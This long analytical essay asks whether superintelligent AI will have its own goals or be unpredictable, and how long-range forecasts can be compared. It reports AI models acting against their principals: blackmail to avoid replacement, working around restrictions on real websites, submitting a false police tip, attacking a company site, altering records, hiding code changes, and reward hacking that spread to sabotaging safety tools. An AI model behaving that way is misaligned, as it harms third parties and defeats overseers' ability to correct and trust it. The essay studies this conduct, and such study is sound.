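Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail partly supports this objection. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. If so, an equally intelligent system trained on different data might not behave this way, which weakens the case that intelligence creates a desire to survive. The behaviour can still be harmful, because a threat can do the same damage whether it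 comes from a settled goal or from imitation.

Situations like the contrived ones in these experiments also occur occasionally in real life. If people gave an AI a million tasks a day and one in 100,000 resembled such a scenario, it would face ten of them a day. So the experiments can reveal a real danger even if they are weak evidence of how the model usually behaves.

Researchers could distinguish imitation from a consistent goal by testing the same model in situations that don't resemble a thriller. A model with a consistent goal of avoiding replacement should also resist training its successor, documenting its work for another system, and recommending a cheaper competitor. If it does all three and resists replacement only when the emails contain a scandal, imitation is the better explanation. A goal of its own becomes much more plausible if it resists in every case, even though this makes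 it do its assigned work less well.

Gulf News says Anthropic claims to have completely removed blackmail from newer models' behaviour, but Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports only "substantial progress" on the original blackmail tests. That progress evidently hasn't stopped all other kinds of misconduct. Newer case studies on the blog examine models that act on their own motivation against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model, influencing an evaluation or steering a human colleague. Their methods include altering records and hiding a change to computer code.

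Training can also produce goals that developers never intended. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an Anthropic paper from November 2025 on reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The paper's experimental model, which was trained on real coding tasks, also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious people and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to do so.

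This is better evidence of unassigned goals than the blackmail, because the behaviour spread beyond the kind of task that training rewarded. But the goal in the article's title, to maximise reward, still came from training. The experiment therefore shows that developers can create goals by accident, but not that a sufficiently intelligent system will develop goals however they train it.

### Unintended actions on real websites

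The objection that researchers made up the scenario doesn't apply to real incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

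A system that pursues an assigned task too persistently is likely to work around restrictions, even if it has no goals of its own. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Claude was interested in unsolved murders. The incidents are therefore evidence of autonomy and persistence, and they show that both can cause trouble even when a system has only the goal it was assigned.

An earlier set of incidents is even harder to interpret. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that an outside partner built tests that were accidentally connected to the internet, while Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package, and Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The consequences were real, but these actions are better evidence of what the models do when they believe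 an attack is only an exercise than of what they want.

### Superintelligence without agency

Some researchers think people could have most of the benefits of superintelligence without building a superintelligent agent. The engineer Eric Drexler made an early version of this case in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He observes that people who study superintelligence usually picture it as a single mind that rationally pursues a goal, an idea that began as a simplified model of human decision makers. He proposes studying instead how people produce AI systems, what the systems do and what they make possible.

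Drexler calls his alternative "comprehensive AI services". Each service performs one kind of task, such as translating a text, designing a bridge or developing another AI system. Together the services could do everything a superintelligence could do, just as a city's businesses can provide almost anything without a single plan. In a passage that *Comprehensive AI services* quotes, Drexler describes agents as "a class of service-providing products", which customers could buy but which AI wouldn't need in order to keep improving.

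Today's AI industry partly fits this picture. Companies sell AI as a service, including agents, and use AI to help develop AI. But one general model often does the work of thousands of Drexler's specialised services. The same model can also answer a question or act as an agent depending on the software around it, so services and agents are less distinct than the word "services" suggests.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, proposes a more specific design with his co-authors in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain observations and answer questions without acting on the world. One use would be helping people build even smarter AI, a job the paper describes as particularly dangerous to give to agents.

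They don't assume that such a system will stay passive by itself, and they describe ways to keep it passive. One is to train it towards a fixed objective that doesn't depend on its effects in the real world. Another is to ask it only counterfactual questions, which are about what would happen if the situation were different. Suppose someone asks an AI whether a bank will fail. If it answers "yes", customers who read the answer may withdraw their money and cause the failure, so an AI rewarded for accuracy could learn to influence events. Asking what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer removes that incentive, because the answer has no effect in the imagined case.

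The usual reply is that competition will favour agents because they are more useful. If an AI only gives advice and a person needs an hour to carry out each of a project's 100 steps, the project takes 100 hours. An agent that needs five minutes a step finishes in just over eight hours. Companies already pay heavily for this speed, and Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day.

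People can also easily turn a system that only answers questions into an agent. A simple program can prompt the system for the next step toward a goal, carry out that step, report the result and repeat. If a company built a superintelligence that only answered questions, a customer could turn it into an agent within days, unless the company controlled how people used it.

This reply is a convincing argument that somebody will build superintelligent agents if they can. Laws or safety concerns could delay that, but the commercial pressure is strong. The reply is a much weaker argument that the agents will have goals of their own. A customer who pays for a translation wants an AI that can work alone for a month, but not one that would rather do something else. Competition therefore favours autonomy and discourages unassigned goals, at least when customers can see them. The danger is that training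 for autonomy creates such goals by accident and nobody notices.

### Does superhuman mathematics separate intelligence from agency?

By August 2026, AI had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, yet it couldn't organise a wedding, one of Cotra's practical tasks. One could conclude that AI has become extremely intelligent without becoming much of an agent. If so, a superintelligence might also be brilliant at solving problems but poor at getting things done.

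Differences in how easily results can be checked explain the evidence better. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning has driven progress in mathematics and coding because software can check the answers. It is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm. Mathematics and practical projects differ in how easily success can be checked as well as in how much agency they need.

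Some of METR's tasks help to separate these two differences. In November Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's measurements and included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Meanwhile, METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5.2 performed strongly on a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, where the aim is to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible.

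| | Result is easy to check | Result is hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no action needed | Competition mathematics: strong | Scoring philosophical arguments: worse than people |
| Many actions needed | NanoGPT Speedrun: strong | Designing useful tests of AI: no success |

Models do well in the left column and badly in the right one. If a lack of agency were the main problem, they should instead do well in the top row and badly in the bottom one. There are only four examples, and they differ in other ways too, but they suggest that the models' main weakness is judging work that has no clear measure of success.

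Long proofs probably also require some agency. A mathematician has to try an approach, notice when it fails and decide what to try next, and an AI that solves a hard problem without step-by-step guidance presumably does something similar. So the results of 2026 don't show high intelligence without autonomy, but they do show superhuman ability in one field without any sign that the AI chose its own problems. This counts a little against the idea that intelligence brings goals of its own. A defender of that idea could answer that mathematical ability is too narrow, and that such goals will appear only when AI surpasses people at nearly everything.

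### What would refute the prediction?

The weak form of the prediction is that people will build superintelligent systems that carry out long projects for assigned goals. It needs a deadline, and it needs a test of superintelligence that doesn't include long projects, because otherwise it would be true by definition. For example, judges could call a system superintelligent if it far outdoes the best experts at answering difficult questions in nearly every field. The prediction would be wrong if, ten years after such a system appeared, nobody had got one to complete a varied set of month-long projects without step-by-step help.

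Earlier evidence could make the weak form less likely. If AI kept improving at mathematics and science until 2030 while its score on the Remote Labor Index stayed near 41 per cent, that would suggest that autonomy is hard to build even when companies are trying. The score rose to that level from 2.5 per cent in 13 months, so such a stall looks unlikely at present.

The strong form of the claim is that any superintelligence will have goals that nobody assigned. A single superintelligence without such goals would refute it, but showing that a system has none is difficult. Researchers could leave the system running with no task, cancel its projects halfway through, tell it that a successor will replace it, and give it chances to gather resources it doesn't need. If it never went beyond its instructions, that would be evidence against the strong form. Supporters could reply that the system was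 hiding its goals, so researchers would also need to examine its internal workings and agree in advance on what a hidden goal would look like.

Before then, researchers could test the strong form by training a series of increasingly capable models in the same way, on text without stories of AI fighting to survive and with no training for or against self-preservation. If the strong form is true, signs of unassigned goals should become more common as the models improve. If those signs stayed equally rare across the series, that would be good evidence against it. Comparing the models companies now sell can't provide this evidence, because each company changes its training to remove the misbehaviour it has found.

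## Will superintelligent AI be unpredictable?

In his 2024 talk, Sutskever said of AI, "The more it reasons, the more unpredictable it becomes." He added that early signs of this were already visible (CEOInterviews, *Ilya Sutskever on AI reasoning*). The claim compares systems that reason more with those that reason less, so researchers can test it on existing AI. The right measurement depends on what "unpredictable" means.

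Sutskever's example of unpredictable AI was chess programs, and Dastin added the 37th move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. But AlphaGo was trained to win, and it won the match. Someone who knew how strong it was could have predicted that result without predicting move 37.

### Unpredictable moves and predictable results

Chess players have ratings based on their past results. The Elo formula turns a lead of d rating points into an expected score, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half:

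expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With a lead of 800 points, 10^(−800/400) is 0.01, so the expected score is 1/1.01, or about 0.99.

| Lead in rating points | Expected score of the stronger player |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

The weaker player can be almost certain that she will lose, but she can't predict how. Suppose she has an independent 40 per cent chance of guessing each of her opponent's moves. Her chance of guessing all 40 moves in a game is 0.4⁴⁰, or about 1 in 8 quadrillion. Even if she were right 80 per cent of the time, her chance would still be only about 1 in 7,500.

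A wider gap in skill between two players tends to make the moves harder to predict but the result easier to predict. The result is most uncertain when the players are equally skilled.

Yudkowsky made a similar point in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). He imagined the world champion Garry Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky was too weak a player to predict different moves for the two, since his best guess for either was whatever move looked best to him, but he could still expect Kasparov to win.

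In *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the essay, a reader objected that this has nothing to do with intelligence. Nobody can predict a single coin toss, but in 1,000 tosses the share of heads will almost certainly be between 45 and 55 per cent. A comment on the original *Belief in Intelligence* offers an answer, using the example of a pinball machine. If we know the probability of every bounce, we can work out where the ball will end up. But according to the comment, knowing the probability of each of Kasparov's choices isn't enough, because we also need to know that he is trying to win.

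We could calculate how likely Kasparov is to win without knowing what he wants if we had a complete list of the probabilities of both players' moves in every position. Nobody has such a list, but knowing what he wants is a very good substitute. It fails if we are wrong about what he wants, so his rating wouldn't help us predict the result if someone had paid him to lose.

### Earlier versions of the idea

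Others linked intelligence with unpredictability long before Sutskever. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that learning machines might develop strategies their programmers hadn't foreseen. In 1993 the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge said that writers who tried to imagine a world with superhuman machines felt "an opaque wall across the future".

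Contributors to Arbital, a website about the theory of AI safety, later coined the term "Vingean uncertainty". It describes how we become less confident about a program's exact actions and more confident about the outcome as the program becomes more intelligent. They rejected the idea that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own.

Sutskever's version differs by making reasoning the cause of unpredictability. But reasoning can also make a system easier to predict. A weak language model that has to multiply 37 by 48 in one step might give any of several wrong answers. A model that works through the multiplication will answer 1,776, which anyone with a calculator could have predicted. More reasoning should make answers more predictable when people can find the right answer themselves, and less predictable when they can't or when there are many good answers. People would presumably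 use a superintelligence mostly on problems they couldn't solve, so Sutskever's claim is more plausible for those problems than for ordinary questions.

Researchers could test the claim about actions by pausing a system at random points in many tasks. Experts would see five things it might do next and give a probability for each. The researchers would then repeat the test with the same system, but let it reason ten times as long before each step. If the experts' forecasts were as accurate as before, the claim would be wrong, at least for that system. The researchers would need to score tasks with a known best answer separately.

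### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that people can never fully predict a superintelligence. By unpredictability he means that we can't "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions a system will take, even if we know its final goals. His proof has four steps:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
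2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. The person would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition must be false.

He repeated the proof in *On Controllability of AI* (2020).

The proof shows at most that nobody can predict every decision correctly, so it doesn't rule out predicting 95 per cent of them. Yampolskiy accepts this and writes that better-than-random statistical prediction may still be possible.

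According to the proof, anyone who could predict a superintelligent system's decisions could make those decisions herself, and would therefore be superintelligent too. This holds for a person without tools, but someone with a copy of the system could run it, read off its decisions and make the same ones without being superintelligent. Running a copy would be a poor safety method if the system behaved differently when it suspected a test, but the proof doesn't rule out predicting decisions this way.

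Being able to predict a system's decisions shows that a person is as smart as the system only if she can predict its decisions on hard problems. A beginner can predict a world champion's move when only one move is legal. Anyone who knows that a system always shuts down at six o'clock can predict what it will do then.

So the proof shows that no unaided person could predict every decision of a superintelligence across nearly all domains. This follows almost directly from the definition of superintelligence.

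Yampolskiy also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the amount of surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence, but the proof doesn't support this. A superintelligence would play noughts and crosses no better than a careful ten-year-old, and its moves would surprise hardly anyone. Less intelligent creatures can also be hard to predict, as cats are for people. The Arbital contributors note that an AI less competent than people could still surprise them if it searched among options that people find hard to consider.

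Yampolskiy also cites results from computer science, such as Rice's theorem, which implies that no single method can determine for every program whether it will behave in a certain way. But engineers can still prove things about particular programs, especially ones they designed with a proof in mind.

### Predicting that a system will stay within limits

Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will "forever" make completely safe AI impossible. This doesn't follow from his proof, because we can know that all of an AI's possible actions share some property without knowing which action it will take. For example, a chess program can surprise the world champion and still never make an illegal move.

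This is much harder to know outside a game. Arbital describes an agent that could win with options we "couldn't invent, and wouldn't understand" even if we saw them in advance. It points out that people in the 10th century couldn't have contained people from the 20th, although both were human. A medieval builder might have proved that no ladder could reach the top of his castle wall, but the proof would not have protected the castle from aircraft.

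Limits set by the laws of physics are probably the most trustworthy. The Arbital contributors doubt that even an arbitrarily smart agent could turn lead into gold using ordinary chemical reagents, and the physicist Michael Nielsen has argued that physical laws let us rule out some futures. Limits that depend on human psychology are among the weakest, because people are complicated and others have repeatedly found surprising ways to manipulate them. An example is a rule that a superintelligence must persuade a guard before it can use the internet.

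Forecasters could test whether results are predictable by estimating, before a system starts a task, the probability that it will succeed and the probability that it will break each limit on a list. If these estimates were as well calibrated and informative for systems that reason a lot as for systems that reason little, Sutskever's claim would be wrong about results. The test would not cover limits that nobody thought to list, though, and Arbital's argument is about those.

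### Different answers from the same system

Even if a chess program always plays the same move in a given position, its opponent may be unable to predict that move. Language models are also unpredictable in another way, because they usually choose words partly at random and can answer the same question differently if asked twice. Using the same random numbers each time would make the answers repeatable but wouldn't help anyone predict them the first time.

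The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) thinks this kind of inconsistency matters for safety. He observed that most work on the danger of misaligned AI assumes a superintelligence would pursue its goals very consistently. Yet humans, apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, are in his words a "hot mess" of irrational behaviour and changing objectives.

He and others then tested the idea on language models in *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026). The paper divides a model's error into bias, which is the same in every run, and variance, which differs between runs. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, and three models each answer it four times.

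| Answers | Average | Bias squared | Variance | Total error | Share due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 14, 14, 14 | 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| 11, 15, 11, 15 | 13 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| 6, 14, 6, 14 | 10 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 100% |

The last column is what Hägele and colleagues call "error-incoherence". For multiple-choice questions they used a version of the same calculation based on probabilities.

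Researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Chinese Qwen3 models. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, real software problems, and questions about how an AI would behave in situations that matter for safety. The models generally answered each question at least 30 times. When asked one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time.

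On every task, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could be partly because hard questions need more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared runs on the same question. The longer half of the runs were less consistent than the shorter half, but about as accurate.

Another of their experiments counts against Sutskever's view, although this result appears to support it. When they gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore be a symptom of difficulty, as when a student spends a long time on an exam question because she keeps changing her mind. Giving every student more time would probably make their answers better and more consistent.

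Averaging several answers helped much more. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers to each science question from o4-mini and averaged up to 32 at a time. As theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged. In the table's middle row, averaging four independent answers would cut the variance from 4 to 1 and its share of the error from 31 to 10 per cent. But an agent can't send four different emails and average them, so averaging doesn't help with actions the agent can't undo.

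The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions were equally or slightly less consistent. In an artificial task, networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, their knowledge of where to go improved faster than their ability to move there steadily, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

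Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Their blog post gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

### Objections to the "hot mess" results

The blogger RobertM criticised the paper in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), mainly because error-incoherence measures the share of the error that comes from variance, not the size of the error. If bias contributes 0.000001 to the error and variance contributes 0.001, the system is 99.9 per cent "incoherent" but hardly ever wrong, and it could be extremely good at pursuing a goal. A broken model that always gives the same wrong answer would have an incoherence of zero. RobertM also notes that the errors of larger versions of Google's Gemma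 3 were more consistent on four of five groups of questions and slightly less consistent on the hardest group.

A co-author of the paper agreed in the comments on RobertM's post that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. In a longer reply, Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the hastily written blog post but defended the paper. He argued that measured trends are a better guide to superintelligence than thought experiments, and that companies work to reduce their models' total error, not to change the balance between bias and variance. The first argument would be stronger if the trend with model size were clear, but he calls it complex.

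*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* challenges the comparison of long and short runs on the same question. For many questions, a long argument can make more answer options look plausible than a short one can. Answers from longer runs would then vary more because of the questions, regardless of which model was answering.

Hägele and colleagues raise what may be the most important caveat for superintelligence. They think their tasks rewarded what people actually wanted, but they worry that where training rewards something else, consistent errors would come to dominate as models improve. Reward hacking is a failure of that kind.

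A better test of consistency would assign reasoning lengths at random, run each system 100 times on each task, and report both the variance and its share of the error. If variance didn't rise with the assigned length, longer reasoning wouldn't be making the system less consistent. The experiment with reasoning budgets comes fairly close to this test, and its results mostly count against Sutskever's claim.

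### Predicting whether a model will succeed

Other researchers have tried to predict whether an existing model will succeed on a question it hasn't seen, which is easier than predicting what the next generation of models will be able to do. A team that includes José Hernández-Orallo developed a method for this and described it in a 2025 preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues). *Nature* published the final version in 2026.

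The method rates each question on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science. Ratings range from 0, for a question that doesn't require the ability, to "5 or above". GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people. The team gave the questions to 15 language models and estimated each model's ability on every scale, defined as the difficulty level at which the model succeeds half the time.

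For example, one small reasoning model had abilities of 4.2 to 4.5 on three reasoning scales. A typical question in a set of school mathematics problems needed levels of 0 to 2, and the model got 90.5 per cent of that set right. Questions in a much harder set needed levels of about 4 or 5, and the model got 13.3 per cent of those right.

To predict individual answers, the team trained a separate statistical predictor for each language model, using the questions' ratings and the model's record of success. They scored each predictor by AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5, and perfect separation of right from wrong answers scores 1.

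The average score was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for whole benchmarks that were not in the predictor's training data. Microsoft's *ADeLe* describes the method as about 88 per cent accurate for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, even on unfamiliar tasks. That figure may be a misreading of the paper's AUROC scores, which were 0.88 and 0.87 for those two models on familiar tasks. AUROC isn't the percentage of correct predictions.

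These results count against the idea that AI is simply unpredictable. But the preprint's figures for individual models also give Sutskever some support.

| Model | Trained to reason at length? | Questions right | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 71% | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | No | 65% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| o1 | Yes | 84% | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen 14B | Yes | 70% | 0.83 | 0.69 |
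| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen 7B | Yes | 56% | 0.81 | 0.68 |

On new benchmarks, it was harder to predict which questions the reasoning models would get right. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the collection had too few very hard questions to challenge the best models. That could explain the result for o1, but not for Qwen 14B, which got about as many questions right as GPT-4o but was much harder to predict. Reasoning itself may make success less predictable, or the cause may be some other difference between the models, such as the two Qwen models having learned partly by imitating a larger model.

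The predictor was worse at identifying which questions o1 would get right than it was for GPT-4o, but better at estimating how many. On new benchmarks, its probabilities differed from actual success rates by only 1.5 percentage points for o1, compared with 5.8 points for GPT-4o.

This method would be hard to apply to a superintelligence. The collection has very few good questions at level 5 or above, and people may not be able to rate problems they can't solve. The method also predicts whether a system will succeed at an assigned task, not what it will try to do, although Zhou and colleagues encourage others to add scales for values and behavioural tendencies.

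### Can anyone predict the character of an unpredictable AI?

Sutskever predicted in one talk that superintelligence would be unpredictable, agentic and self-aware. Yampolskiy ends his paper on unpredictability by predicting that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals, which resemble Omohundro's "drives". Critics can object that anyone who calls superintelligence unpredictable should not predict its character.

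The usual reply is that we can predict an agent's aims and limits without predicting its actions. For example, we can predict that Kasparov will try to win and will follow the rules without knowing his next move. Arbital makes a similar point about a giant alien machine. If we found metal pipes and superconducting cables inside it, we could infer that it moved energy efficiently, even if we didn't know what the energy was for.

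Bostrom used this kind of reply against Vinge. He argued that people will create the first superintelligence, so they should be able to influence its values, and that a being with such advanced technology will make the world fit its values. We could therefore predict a good deal about the future by working out which values people are likely to give the superintelligence.

This reply shows that the predictions are consistent with one another, but each still needs its own evidence. Kasparov has spent his life winning chess games, so we know he wants to win. We have no similar evidence about what a superintelligence would want, and Bostrom's argument assumes that its makers will manage to give it the values they choose. If they fail, then even if we knew exactly how capable it was, we could predict that it would probably get what it wanted without knowing what that was.

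The objection does succeed against the extreme view that nothing about a superintelligence is predictable, because someone who holds that view can't consistently predict that it will seize power or cure diseases. It also succeeds against people who appeal to unpredictability selectively. For example, a pessimist might argue that nobody can know whether a superintelligence will be kind, yet insist that it will be hostile. An optimist might dismiss every warning as speculation and still be sure that it will follow instructions.

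## How can forecasts be compared before their outcomes are known?

It may be decades before anyone knows whether superintelligence will be self-aware, have goals of its own or be unpredictable. Governments and companies can't wait that long to decide whose forecasts to use, so researchers have looked for ways to compare forecasts sooner. Most of these methods replace the question people care about with one whose answer will be known within a few years, or even weeks. How useful a method is depends on how closely the substitute question is related to the original.

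### Early indicators

People who disagree about the distant future often expect different events in the next few years. An indicator question asks about one of those events. The most useful questions have answers that aren't already close to certain and would change an observer's mind about the distant future.

Suppose an observer thinks two views about AI agency are equally likely. The "drives" view is that capable AI tends to develop goals nobody assigned, and the "tools" view is that it pursues only the goals people give it. Supporters of each view estimate the probability of two events by the end of 2028. The first is that a leading model resists replacement in an experiment whose rules both sides have approved. The second is that a model on public sale copies itself to an outside computer without being told to.

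| | Resists replacement | Copies itself |
|---|---|---|
| Probability on the drives view | 60% | 30% |
| Probability on the tools view | 20% | 10% |
| Observer's overall probability | 40% | 20% |
| Belief in the drives view if it happens | 75% | 75% |
| Belief in the drives view if it doesn't | 33% | 44% |
| Average change in belief | 20 points | 10 points |

The last row weights each possible change by its probability. The observer has a 40 per cent chance of seeing a model resist replacement, which would raise belief in the drives view by 25 points, and a 60 per cent chance of not seeing this, which would lower it by about 17. The average change is 20 points. Self-copying would raise the belief by the same amount but is less likely to happen, so the average change from asking about it is half as large.

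If both events happen, their probabilities should be multiplied only if the events are independent on each view. Multiplying gives 18 per cent on the drives view and 2 per cent on the tools view, which would raise belief in the drives view to 90 per cent. But the two events may have a common cause. In the extreme case, models copy themselves only if they also resist replacement. The chance of seeing both events is then the chance of self-copying, which is 30 per cent on the drives view and 10 per cent on the tools view. Belief in the drives view should then rise only to 75 per cent, because multiplying would count the same evidence twice.

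To avoid this, the observer can ask each side for the probability of every combination of answers. Two yes-or-no indicators have four combinations, but ten have 1,024.

### Adversarial collaboration

*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) describes adversarial collaboration, in which researchers with conflicting models design studies together to test their competing predictions. People who disagree about the year 2100 can try to agree on what would change their minds, even though they can't run the study that would settle the matter.

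*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a Forecasting Research Institute project in which 22 people spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 discussing the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Half of them, mostly AI safety researchers, were worried about this. The other half, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, thought it very unlikely. "Unworried" is only a rough label for the second group, since some of them said that even a 1 per cent risk would be high.

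Their views hardly converged. The median forecast fell from 25 to 20 per cent among worried participants and rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent among unworried ones. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to how governments and the public had responded to AI that spring, so the debate itself seems to have changed views even less than these figures suggest.

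Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the disagreement. The unworried participants typically spent 80 hours on the project and the worried ones 31. But the groups were small and hand-picked, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of the worried participants.

The participants and organisers also suggested about 250 possible indicators and made forecasts on the best ones. The most promising was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". The table shows the forecasts of two participants, under pseudonyms, whose disagreement was typical.

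| | Blake (unworried) | Yael (worried) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe, now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If it doesn't | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

A finding by METR would widen the gap, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly more. If METR found nothing, the gap would narrow. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two participants' probabilities of a finding into a single figure of about 22.2 per cent. Weighting the gap under each outcome by that outcome's probability gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points. The best indicator in the study would therefore be expected to narrow the 22.7-point gap by about one point.

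The expected gap depends on whose probability one uses for METR finding these abilities. With Yael's 31.5 per cent, it is still 22.7 points, because a consistent forecaster can't expect new evidence to push her forecast in a particular direction. If she did, she should change it now. With Blake's 15 per cent, the gap shrinks to 20.9 points, entirely because Blake thinks METR is less likely than Yael does to find these abilities.

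For both groups, the most informative question that would resolve by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers said they had halved their own estimates, the median worried participant would lower their forecast to 6 per cent, while the median unworried participant would not change theirs. For the unworried group, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried. Several popular topics, including faster American economic growth and compulsory testing of AI systems, would not have changed the median forecast in either group.

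An indicator can surprise both sides without helping to settle their dispute. One question was whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. The median forecast was 10 per cent among worried participants and 20 per cent among unworried ones. AI has since solved some famous open problems, though whether they count depends on the question's exact rules. But the worried group's median forecast of the disputed risk would have been 20 per cent after a "yes" and about 24 per cent after a "no", while the unworried group's would have stayed close to 0.1 per cent.

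The groups agreed more about the long run. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI will surpass people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100. The worried group gave a 40 per cent chance of severe harm from AI, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, within the next thousand years, and the unworried group gave 30 per cent. But they expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future at very different times, with a median date of 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the unworried group. They also disagreed about how to weigh evidence, which no indicator for 2030 is likely to settle. The worried participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, and the unworried participants gave more to the observation that the world usually changes slowly.

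People may also be poor judges of what would change their minds. One question asked about two AI-caused disasters by 2030, the second deadlier than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median worried participant said such events would raise the chance of catastrophe to 37 per cent. When worried participants spent about an hour on a similar question, their median answer was 17 per cent, meaning the disasters would lower the chance of catastrophe, perhaps by serving as a warning. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask how participants would respond to combinations of indicators, so adding up the effects of several risks double counting.

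In August 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute announced results from a related project that interviewed AI experts to find better indicators. On average, its questions for 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions on existing forecasting sites. The project measured informativeness by how much the answers would change the forecasts of eight superforecasters, which isn't necessarily how much the answers should change them. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened four of the indicators to the public, along with the question of whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. Most of the indicators in the 2023 collaboration resolve in 2030, so no one can check until then whether the participants change their minds as they said they would.

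### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say, so it can produce a result within weeks. An organiser might divide 40 people into two groups that can't communicate and ask everyone for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The people whose answers come closest to the other group's median win a prize.

If the members of both groups are careful and well informed, the best way to predict what the others will conclude is to study the question properly. A forecaster who skips the reading, or who gives an extreme number to attract attention, will probably lose. Ordinary scoring can't create this incentive for a question about 2100, because most of the forecasters will be dead by then.

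But the prize goes to people who match the other group, whether or not that group is right. To win, a forecaster who thinks the chance is 3 per cent and expects the others to say 10 should answer 10. If both groups share an error, the method rewards people for repeating it. Rosenberg and colleagues report that in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030. AI reached that standard in 2025. If the organisers had scored the superforecasters against a second group of superforecasters, anyone who answered 2025 would have done badly and anyone who answered 2035 would probably have done very well. Scoring them against the experts would have helped a little, but the experts' date was also too late.

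The tournament also measured how well participants predicted one another's forecasts. In July 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that, among both superforecasters and experts, those who were better at this tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. This could mean that more skilful forecasters saw less danger, or only that people whose views were close to the median could predict it well by assuming that others thought as they did. When some of the tournament's questions resolved, participants' accuracy on them had no clear relation to their views of long-term risk. How well people predict one another's forecasts may therefore be a poor guide to how well they predict events.

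### Named judges

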